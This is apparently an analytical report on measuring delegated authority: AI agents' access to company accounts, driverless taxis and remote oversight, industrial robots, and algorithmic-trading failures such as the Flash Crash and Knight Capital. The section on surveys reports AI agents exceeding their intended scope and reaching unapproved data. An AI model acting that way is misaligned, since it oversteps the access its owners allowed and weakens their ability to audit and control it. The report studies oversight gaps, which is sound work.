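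Signing each request would help with shared sessions too. A customer might log in, let an agent in her browser fill the basket, and then pay for the goods herself. If the browser signed only the agent's requests, the shop could tell that the agent chose the goods and the customer paid for them. But a signature would not show what she had allowed the agent to do, and a hijacked agent's requests could still carry valid signatures.

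Operators who want to avoid blocks or fees have a reason not to sign their agents' requests, so a count of signed requests would be a lower bound on agent traffic. Growth in the count could also reflect wider use of signatures rather than more agents. Researchers could estimate how much traffic the count misses by sending their own agents to participating sites, some signed and some working through ordinary browsers, and checking how many the networks recognised.

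## Agent access inside companies, sanctioned and unsanctioned

Many agents on a company's systems sign in with an account that a person or another program already uses, so the company's logs show the account but not who was using it. Otherwise, companies should be able to identify agents more easily than websites, which have to guess, because someone at the company usually let the agents in.

### Whose account the agent uses

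Suppose the online shop wants an agent to answer customers' emails and refund faulty orders. It can give the agent access to the order system in any of these ways:

- An identity of its own. The shop creates an account for the agent alone, which can read orders and refund up to $100. The logs name the agent, and closing the account affects nothing else.
- A shared service account. A service account is a login for software. The shop's stock and delivery programs already share one, so a developer gives the agent the same password. The agent can now change stock levels and reroute parcels, and the logs don't show which program did what.
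- An employee's login. The customer service manager connects the agent to her own account. She used to work in purchasing and payroll, and nobody removed her old permissions. The agent can therefore approve suppliers and read salaries, and the logs record its actions as hers.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group. Asked how agents identify themselves, 52% said they use an application or workload identity (a login for a particular program), 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 43% covers organisations with anywhere from one agent to all of their agents on shared accounts.

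An agent that uses someone else's account also gets that account's permissions. Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's own permissions typically determine its access, and 52% said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Convenience is probably part of the reason. More than a quarter said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes four days or longer, whereas reusing a password takes a minute.

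Baron found that 32% of organisations can distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The survey's best-known result, that 68% can't clearly do so, counts everyone else, presumably including some who manage it fairly well. The headline of ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* also wrongly refers to workers instead of organisations. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. The results support the claim that most companies have some doubt about who did what, but not that two-thirds can't tell at all.

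Later surveys also find that agents often use people's accounts. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports that about half of the companies surveyed by Delinea, which sells identity security software, let agents act with the rights of whoever launched them. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks survey in which 53% of engineers recorded agents' actions under the engineers' own identities or personal access tokens, and 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

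In a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm working for the security company Cequence, only 3% of organisations said their agents share or inherit credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This seems to conflict with the earlier 43%, but up to 45% of EMA's respondents may have agents on shared accounts. Only 54.5% said they require a unique identity for every agent and enforce this. Another 32.2% require one but don't enforce it consistently, so they could easily have such agents, and would then have chosen "shared service account" in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey.

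Agents also tend to keep their access after finishing a task. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the IT leaders in Delinea's survey had no automatic way to remove access when a session ends. In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. EMA found that 30% of pilot projects had been paused or stopped, and many of the abandoned agents still had credentials. The total access agents hold can therefore grow even while companies use fewer of them.

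### How often agents exceed their access

Six surveys from 2026 asked whether AI systems had gone beyond what the company intended, or whether the company had lost track of them. Their results range from about 25% to 87%.

| Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at US firms | Do agents reach data outside their approval? | Yes at about 40% of organisations |
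| Cequence, survey by EMA | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope? | 65%, of which 29% had a measurable impact and 36% a near miss |
| Delinea | 2,254 IT and security leaders at firms with 500 or more employees that use AI | Did an AI tool or agent reach sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year? | 87%, including suspected cases |
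| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Did AI connect to a system, reach data or start an action without approval? | About 25% for each of the three |
| Salt Security, survey by Salt Labs | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Did an agent do something nobody intended, expected or authorised in the past year? | 49.8%, including suspected cases |
| Avanade, survey by Vanson Bourne | 3,600 business managers at firms with revenue above $500 million | Has AI led to a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions? | 25% of firms that deployed AI quickly |

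Much of the spread comes from the wording. Delinea (2026) announced that 87% of IT leaders "say" an AI tool or agent had exceeded its scope, but Clubic reports that only about three-quarters of that group, or roughly 65% of all respondents, had confirmed it. Delinea's question also covers chatbots and other AI tools, and Salt's covers any unexpected action, including harmless ones. EMA had only 202 respondents, so its 65% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points even if the sample were random, which is far too small to explain the gap between 25% and 87%.

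These figures count companies, so they don't measure the chance that a given agent will misbehave. If every agent had an independent 1% chance of exceeding its access in a year, about 10% of companies with ten agents would see it happen, and about 63% of companies with a hundred. The share of companies with an incident can therefore rise steeply as companies deploy more agents, even if each agent is as reliable as before. To distinguish less reliable agents from more numerous ones, a survey would need to ask how many agents a company runs and how many of them exceeded their access.

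### Confidence and records

Fewer respondents claim visibility into AI systems when the question is specific. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 84% of Illumio's respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore made the first claim but not the second. The two answers are compatible if "visibility" means knowing which systems an agent uses. The word "full" also affects the answers. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders in Rubrik's survey claimed full visibility into their agents, a figure Rubrik's report describes as probably too high.

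In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege necessary, so at least 61% were confident without limiting access that way. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes agents without least privilege as running on broad standing permissions, which some companies rarely or never review. In March 2026, Delinea found that 87% of IT decision-makers considered their identity security ready for AI-driven automation, while 46% called their identity governance around AI deficient, so at least 33% must have said both.

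Audit findings cast further doubt on this confidence. Delinea surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders for a report published in October. While 95% were confident that their access controls would survive an outside audit, 26% had audit findings about access that recurred in consecutive years, and 25% had findings that stayed open for at least three years. These findings are self-reported and concern access in general, not only agents. But respondents have less room to be optimistic about an audit finding, because it is a specific, recorded event.

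Survey results also differ on how much companies let AI do alone, again mostly because the definitions differ. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that between 54% and 59% of the managers Avanade surveyed, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. These types include forecasting models and older process automation. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 13% had fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and required review for riskier ones. The two groups total 66%, which is not far from Avanade's figures.

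Of Illumio's respondents, 70% also said their organisations now let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That suggests growing autonomy, but a company that handed over one trivial decision counts the same as one that handed over a thousand important ones, and respondents may not remember last year's rules accurately.

### Agents the company never approved

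Unsanctioned use, often called shadow AI, is when employees use AI tools or agents without their employer's approval. For example, a salesperson might click "Allow" to let an AI scheduling assistant read her work email and calendar. This creates an OAuth grant, a permission for one program to act in another on her behalf. The assistant receives a token that may still work long after she has forgotten the grant, and the IT department may never learn that the token exists.

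In Delinea's companion survey of 2,250 employees outside IT, 76% said they had bypassed the approval process for AI at some point. That figure doesn't separate people who did so once from people who do it every day. According to Clubic, 48% said they always or regularly access company data through AI without formal approval, which is a better guide to normal behaviour.

Other surveys give lower figures. Raconteur's *Unapproved AI use shows adoption is outpacing governance* cites a finding by the identity company Okta that 52% of knowledge workers use unapproved AI tools. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) surveyed only 492 knowledge workers. A year earlier, 1Password's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) put the share between 25% in the United States and 30% in Singapore. The two companies surveyed different people and may have asked different questions, so their figures don't show that unapproved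 use doubled in a year.

These surveys mostly measure the use of AI tools, not agents' access. An adviser at Okta told Raconteur that ChatGPT could be an unapproved tool at a firm that subscribes to Claude. An employee who pastes a contract into ChatGPT may leak confidential information, but she hasn't given any agent a credential.

Delinea also asked IT leaders how their *most recent* AI tool or agent got its access, and 34% said that a business team had granted it without supervision or an employee had done so without formal approval. Other surveys should also ask about the latest case, because this comes much closer to measuring the share of grants that escape approval than asking whether any ever have. The true share may be higher, because IT leaders can't report grants they don't know about.

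### What network and software records show

Records from company systems don't depend on anyone's honesty or memory. Reco (2026), a security company, used data from its own platform to estimate that four in five AI tools run without IT oversight. The share of tools that are unsanctioned can differ greatly from the share of employees who use them or the share of AI use they account for. If a company's 100 employees all use the same two approved tools, and one employee also uses eight unapproved ones, then 80% of the company's tools are unsanctioned but only 1% of its employees use them. If those eight tools account for 50 of the company's 1,000 AI sessions in a week, they make up only 5% of its use.

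Akamai (2026) reports that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security, and that a small group of power users causes the vast majority of the exposure. If so, the few employees who constantly bypass approval matter more than the 76% who have done it at all. A rare tool can still matter a lot. Reco warns that the less visible tools include browser agents and automation software that hold standing permissions and can act independently.

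Salt Security has the most useful record of change because it measured the same thing twice. It found MCP-related infrastructure in 16.7% of its customers' environments in January 2026 and in 21.6% in August. Some of the increase could come from new customers or better detection. Salt doesn't separate approved servers from unapproved ones, and it counts an environment with one test server the same as one with hundreds of servers connected to live databases.

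Salt's telemetry seems inconsistent with its own survey. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 33% of respondents had found an unauthorised, unknown or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, and that 54% had found or suspected one. Yet the telemetry showed MCP infrastructure of any kind at only 21.6% of customers. The respondents' companies may use MCP more than Salt's customers do, or Salt's monitoring may miss servers on employees' laptops. Either way, 21.6% shouldn't be treated as the share of all companies that use MCP.

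The number of unapproved agents a company finds also depends on how thoroughly it looks. Palo Alto Networks found that 43% of organisations had discovered agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the past year, but only 9% could automatically discover and classify such activity across their cloud systems. If more companies buy discovery tools, the 43% figure will probably rise even if employees stop connecting new agents.

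Reco, Akamai and Salt all sell security products, and independent measurements from networks or employees' devices are hard to find. The alternatives are mostly opinion surveys. *The AI Security Gap*, from the professional association ISACA, reports that 90% of respondents believe employees in their organisation use AI, but that figure doesn't separate approved from unapproved use. In a survey by Avanade, a consultancy, 31% of managers reported unapproved tools in use. That is far below Delinea's 76%, but managers may not know what their staff use.

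### Which results to rely on

Security companies benefit when buyers feel exposed, and they choose both the questions and the headlines of the surveys they sponsor. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey and helped write the questionnaire. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) says that a gap between the deployment of agents and the security around them recurs in most of the research the firm sees and carries out. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the sponsors didn't share the same interest. Deloitte's *AI agents scaling faster* reports that only 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders say their organisations have a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte has less to gain from alarm about security in particular, but consultancies like it sell help with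 governance.

The sponsors' findings also include signs of caution. Apono, which also sells access management, found that 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7's *Cybersecurity concerns slow AI agent adoption, report finds*. Delinea, however, reported that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI. Both can be true of the same company, since security staff may delay an official project while colleagues demand exceptions. The delays fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt AI slowly, at least for projects that go through official channels.

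The finding that agents often act through accounts made for people or other programs is fairly reliable. Several surveys support it with different questions, and respondents have little reason to invent a practice that makes their own company look careless. A sample of 228 is large enough to show that the practice is common, but too small to distinguish a true share of 35% from one of 50%. The percentages for agents exceeding their access are much less reliable, and they can't be compared between surveys to find a trend.

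Timed exercises would provide better evidence than more survey questions about confidence. In Salt's survey, only 15.7% of respondents thought they could reconstruct everything an agent did the previous day within minutes, and 64.5% expected to need hours or days of manual work. An auditor could test these guesses by picking ten agents at random, asking the company to list every account and token each one can use, and timing how long it takes to establish what they did the day before. If she drew the sample from the company's OAuth grants and service accounts rather than its list of approved agents, it might include agents that nobody had approved.

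## AI control of vehicles, robots and industrial equipment

An audit that starts from accounts and access tokens will miss a self-driving taxi, which can do harm through its steering and brakes without logging in to anything. Companies and industry bodies publish large totals for such machines, but most totals include automation that doesn't use AI.

### What to count

Suppose the online shop buys two robot arms for its warehouse. One folds boxes by repeating the same movements. The other picks up products it has never handled before, using a camera and a model that learned to grip objects from examples. The shop's developer then gives her language-model agent a tool that can start, stop and redirect both arms. Some published MCP tools already control physical devices similarly.

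On its own, the box-folding arm uses no AI. A learned model steers the picking arm, but that model can only pick things up. Once the agent can command both arms, an AI system decides when the box-folding arm runs, although the arm's program hasn't changed.

A useful count would therefore record, for each machine, whether a learned model determines its movements and whether an AI agent can give it commands. One of the shop's two robots has a learned model, and both take commands from an agent. A count of robots alone would be the same before and after the developer connected her agent.

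### Driverless taxis in service

Driverless taxis belong in the count because learned models steer them. Waymo, Google's sister company, has the largest American service. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The ten largest city fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars, so a total of 4,000 is plausible.

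California has the best data, because its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes figures on rides and miles every quarter. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. In the third quarter, rides fell by 3% from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million, while miles rose by 18%, to 33.3 million. Cars drove most of the extra miles without a rider, which raised the share of empty miles from 41.1% to 47.9%.

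AI did much more driving that summer, even though the number of rides fell slightly. Miles are a better measure than rides of the authority AI exercises, because a car can hit a cyclist just as easily when it has no passengers.

Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. In July, its AI chief claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September, the claimed total was over one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), a distance Waymo drives in California about every three days. Later that month, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that only eight Tesla robotaxis had been active in Austin over seven days. Tesla also operates elsewhere, but its cumulative mileage total would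 keep rising even if its fleet shrank.

The safety claim also adds little information. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, where the CPUC counts any contact, however minor. At that rate, a fleet would have only about two collisions in 380,000 miles, and both might be too minor to count as "notable".

Companies also use the word "autonomous" loosely. Tesla told the US Senate that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) said only that the fleet seemed to have begun driving unsupervised. A car with an employee on board who can stop it has less autonomy than one without, so a count should list the two separately.

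Baidu, which runs one of China's largest robotaxi services, reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025. That figure is self-reported and a year older than Waymo's, so it doesn't show which service is larger now.

### Who can override a driverless car

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help their vehicles. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' letters with delays from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker.

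| Company | What a remote worker can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice, which the car can reject | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Change the car's path; as a last resort, take control at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Give advice, which the truck can reject | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
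| Zoox | Give guidance, which the car can reject | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but as of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

These delays are much shorter than the time a person needs to respond. According to Waymo's letter, an average request takes "a matter of seconds", including the time for someone to look at the scene and answer. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. Its remote staff are closest to the consultant role on Feng's scale, since the car leads and requests their input. Unlike most consultants, though, they see a car only when it sends a request.

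Remote advice can also make a car less safe. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### How many cars each remote worker covers

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per worker was lower, because some of the fleet is always charging or in for repair. Waymo refused to give Senator Ed Markey an official ratio.

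Human Progress contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. It concludes that Waymo's system handles the vast majority of situations without help. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two countries' technology, because the Chinese ratio reflected what regulators required, not how often cars needed help.

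The number of requests per mile would be more informative. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, and Waymo called its figures confidential. But the CPUC data give part of the answer. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped a car during 161,824 stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

Waymo's whole fleet drove over four million miles a week in February. At California's rate, that would mean about 19,600 stops a week, or one every 36 minutes for each of the 70 workers. This estimate is rough because it applies a summer rate to winter staffing, and it leaves out requests that didn't involve a stop. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, so even a complete count of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people.

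### Five million robots and no count of AI

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The federation collects sales data from nearly all of the world's suppliers, directly or through national associations, but it estimates the number still in use. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year. Combined with the 9% growth, these figures imply that about 180,000 robots went out of service, though no register confirms this.

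The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows an international standard in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This definition doesn't mention AI, and both of the online shop's arms could meet it. The standard for service robots, which covers machines that carry goods around hospitals and warehouses, requires only that they perform "useful tasks". Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025.

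Most of the five million robots probably run fixed programs. The International Federation of Robotics expects AI to become widespread in robotics over the next five to ten years, which suggests that it isn't yet. But even 1% of those robots would be 50,000 machines, more than ten times Waymo's fleet. A small error in the assumed share of AI-controlled robots would therefore affect an estimate of all AI-controlled machines more than a miscount of driverless taxis would.

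Humanoid robots, which attract much of the publicity, add little to the total. DCNews reports that suppliers sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, and that customers bought many of them to produce training data for AI models, not to do a job. Carmakers that test humanoids typically have fewer than ten. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy* says that humanoids' production work is limited to demonstrations and pilot projects.

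### Mines, delivery drones and industrial plant

Mining companies have used driverless haul trucks since 2008. Rio Tinto supervises its trucks in Western Australia from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Such trucks can follow mapped routes by satellite positioning and stop for obstacles without a learned model, so the number of driverless trucks, like the number of robots, doesn't show how many use one. Delivery drones also mostly fly themselves, while a remote pilot supervises them and can order one to return or land. The total number of deliveries doesn't show how many drones each pilot supervises at once.

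In an early case, Google moved from taking an AI system's advice on data-centre cooling to letting the system act. From 2016, a learned model recommended settings for the cooling equipment and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google announced that the system was setting the controls itself in several data centres. Every five minutes it read the sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A separate local control system checked each instruction, and staff could return the plant to ordinary automatic control at any time. The equipment was the same before and after 2018, so counting machines would not have revealed the change.

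Similarly, in the chemical industry, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced in 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column, which separates liquids by heating them, for 35 days. Most automatic control in chemical plants and power networks is much older and follows fixed formulas. Grid operators, for example, have long used such formulas to adjust power stations' output from moment to moment. A census of automated plants would count these older systems as well as learned controllers.

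### One set of fleets in three rankings

Suppose a region has 1,000 delivery drones, 200 driverless taxis, 20 haul trucks and one large cooling plant, all controlled by learned models. Each drone flies for two hours a day and uses 0.5 kilowatts. Each taxi drives for 15 hours at an average of 6 kilowatts, and each haul truck runs for 22 hours at 800 kilowatts. The cooling plant runs all day at 5,000 kilowatts. A megawatt-hour is roughly what an American home uses in a month.

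| Fleet | Machines | Hours under AI control per day | Energy per day | Loaded mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 megawatt-hour | 10 tonnes |
| Taxis | 200 | 3,000 | 18 megawatt-hours | 400 tonnes |
| Haul trucks | 20 | 440 | 352 megawatt-hours | 8,000 tonnes |
| Cooling plant | 1 | 24 | 120 megawatt-hours | None moved |

The drones rank first by number of machines, the taxis by hours and the haul trucks by energy. The cooling plant ranks last by number of machines and by hours but second by energy, and it does not appear in a ranking by mass.

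Energy and mass roughly indicate how much damage one failure could do, and hours indicate how often failures could occur. None of these measures shows who could be hit. A haul truck in this table weighs 200 times as much as a taxi, but mines can keep people off the roads it uses, which cities can't do for taxis. A report on these fleets should include all the columns and say where the machines operate, because any single total would depend mostly on the column chosen.

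### Physical control beside digital access

Physical control is a small part of AI agent use by number. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, while GitHub alone recorded 13.5 million Copilot sessions in one week of June. The gap is smaller when measured by consequence, because most of what a coding agent does is easy to undo, whereas Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week among people who could be hurt.

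Counting machines can also make control look more dispersed than it is. Waymo's cars all run the company's driving software, so a faulty update could affect thousands of them at once. A count of robots would miss agents whose digital access lets them control physical equipment. If a cooling plant's controls are on a company's network, an agent with the right password, or enough skill to get in without one, can change them.

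For taxis, California's filings come close to a usable register. Other states could require the same data on miles, collisions and remote-assistance stops. They could also ask how many cars are on the road and how many remote staff are on duty in the same hour, which would reveal the ratio of cars to staff that Waymo withholds. California redacts the number of trips in each neighbourhood, so its data don't show where the cars carry people.

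The federation could ask robot suppliers how many of the machines they sell use a learned model to decide their movements. Suppliers wouldn't know about agents that customers connected later, so factory owners would have to report those. Safety regulators for power networks and chemical plants could ask each operator to list the settings that an AI system can change without approval, and the limits on each. An inspector could then switch the system off and time how long staff take to bring the plant under ordinary control.

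## What algorithmic trading shows about measuring delegated authority

Financial exchanges have let computer programs place orders for decades, and regulators and researchers have developed several ways to count what the programs do. In algorithmic trading, a program decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind. Its programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. Many of these programs follow fixed rules and aren't AI agents, but they exercise authority because every completed order commits somebody's money.

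### Inferring automation from behaviour

One way to estimate the amount of algorithmic trading is to count messages, meaning new orders, cancellations and reports of completed trades. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) does this for the New York Stock Exchange, adjusting for the amount of trading. The idea is that a program can revise its price hundreds of times while a person types in one order.

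The number of messages is a poor guide to speed, however. Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues point out in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014) that a program that updates its orders every ten minutes can send many orders per trade without being fast. Even among firms known for high-frequency trading, the ratio of orders to trades varied widely, with a median of about 18, a quarter of the firms at about 3 or less, and another quarter at nearly 64 or more.

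Another approach is to look at what each account holds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, had records of every trade over four days in May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. More than 15,000 accounts traded it. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but kept almost nothing, using three conditions:

- The account traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the first three days.
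- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily trading volume.
- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it ended.

Kirilenko and colleagues classified the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 34% of the volume on the first three days. The rule is clear and easy to repeat, but Kirilenko and colleagues say its cut-offs may need adjusting for other markets. It also misses any program that builds up a large position.

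### One month of trading, several shares

Bouveret and colleagues, writing for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), tested two definitions of high-frequency trading on the same data from 100 shares in nine EU countries in May 2013. The narrower definition included all trading by 20 corporate groups whose main business was high-frequency trading. The broader one included a firm's trading in a share if the quickest 10% of its order changes and cancellations in that share took less than a tenth of a second.

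| What is counted | High-frequency specialists | Firms with very fast orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value of trades | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

High-frequency trading could therefore make up a quarter or three-quarters of the market. Investment banks account for most of the gap between the two columns, because many of them trade quickly without specialising in it. Bouveret and colleagues treat the specialists' share as a lower bound. The broader share is probably an upper bound, since it can include a bank's slow orders for clients as well as its fast orders. Raising the time limit from 50 to 500 milliseconds also raises high-frequency trading's share of the value traded from 37% to 60%.

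The definition can even change the direction of a trend. A German law on high-frequency trading came into force on 15 May 2013, halfway through the data. On the main German exchange, the specialists' share of value then fell from 23% to 19%, while the share under the broader definition rose from 34% to 36%. Supporters and critics of the law could each have cited the figure that suited them, although two weeks of data on either side are too few to judge its effect.

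ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) puts high-frequency trading at around 60% of trading in shares in 2018 and 2019. It uses the legal definition from MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The definition requires infrastructure built for speed, no human involvement in individual orders, and an average of at least two messages a second in one security or four across a trading venue. It differs from both 2013 definitions, so the three figures don't show that high-frequency trading grew.

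Figures for share trading are also a poor guide to other markets. According to ESMA, algorithms handled almost no bond trading until mid-2019, but about 80% of it in the third quarter of that year. The jump may partly reflect how trading venues reported their data. In derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), about 70% of trades at the end of 2019 were not algorithmic, even though high-frequency firms placed most of the orders.

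### Labels on each order

CME, the largest US futures exchange operator, avoids much of this guesswork by requiring traders to mark each electronic order as manual or automated. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) used CME's records to calculate what share of trading was automated for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

| Futures on | Automated share, November 2014 to October 2016 | Automated share, November 2016 to October 2018 |
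|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agricultural products | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Weighted by volume, the automated share of all these futures rose from about 65% to 70%. Haynes and Roberts think manual traders may have switched to automated systems, or firms that already used such systems may have traded more. The labels can't distinguish these explanations, and they cover only electronic trading. Traders arranged all electricity futures in the data privately or in trading pits, so their automated share was zero even if traders consulted software.

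Even with labels, the measured share of trading done by programs also depends on what is counted, because a trade has two sides. Suppose that in 100 equal trades, programs are on both sides of 50, on one side of 40 and on neither side of ten. Programs then account for 70% of the volume on both sides combined. They take part in 90% of the trades, but only 50% of the trades have no person on either side.

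A single marker also doesn't show who made each decision. If a fund manager decides to sell and a program chooses when to send each order, the US marker identifies the orders as automated. MiFID II's more detailed rules require firms to record which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for carrying it out, so the manager would appear in one field and the program in the other. An AI agent that chose the investment and placed the order would appear in both. But regulators would still need to know which algorithm codes belong to AI agents, because a simple program could appear in both fields too.

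### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the report by US regulators, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote, the company gave the job to a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

A rule that sets a program's sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can speed up selling in a panic. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 900. If they then pass contracts rapidly among themselves and volume reaches 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, even if no new buyers have appeared.

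The program started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. By then, unfilled buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

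High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts at first, but together they never held more than about 4,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 while the price fell further. The relationship between their trading and price changes was the same as on the previous three days. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The selling program's role is also disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the program's orders never traded against waiting ones, but later research found that half were market orders, which trade at the best available price.

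An indicator of high-frequency trading would have been misleading that day. High-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. The fund company's program would not have counted as high-frequency because it built up a large position. A marker for automated orders would have included it, but even a perfect count of those orders would not have shown that the program ignored the price.

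### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, explains in SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) how it failed:

1. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions in 2003 but left it on its servers.
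2. In 2005 Knight moved the part that told this function to stop once a customer's order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on the old function.
4. On 1 August customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on, and the old function began sending orders without stopping.

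In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It averaged about 1,500 trades a second, of roughly 100 shares each. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning, and lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which let orders activate the old function there too.

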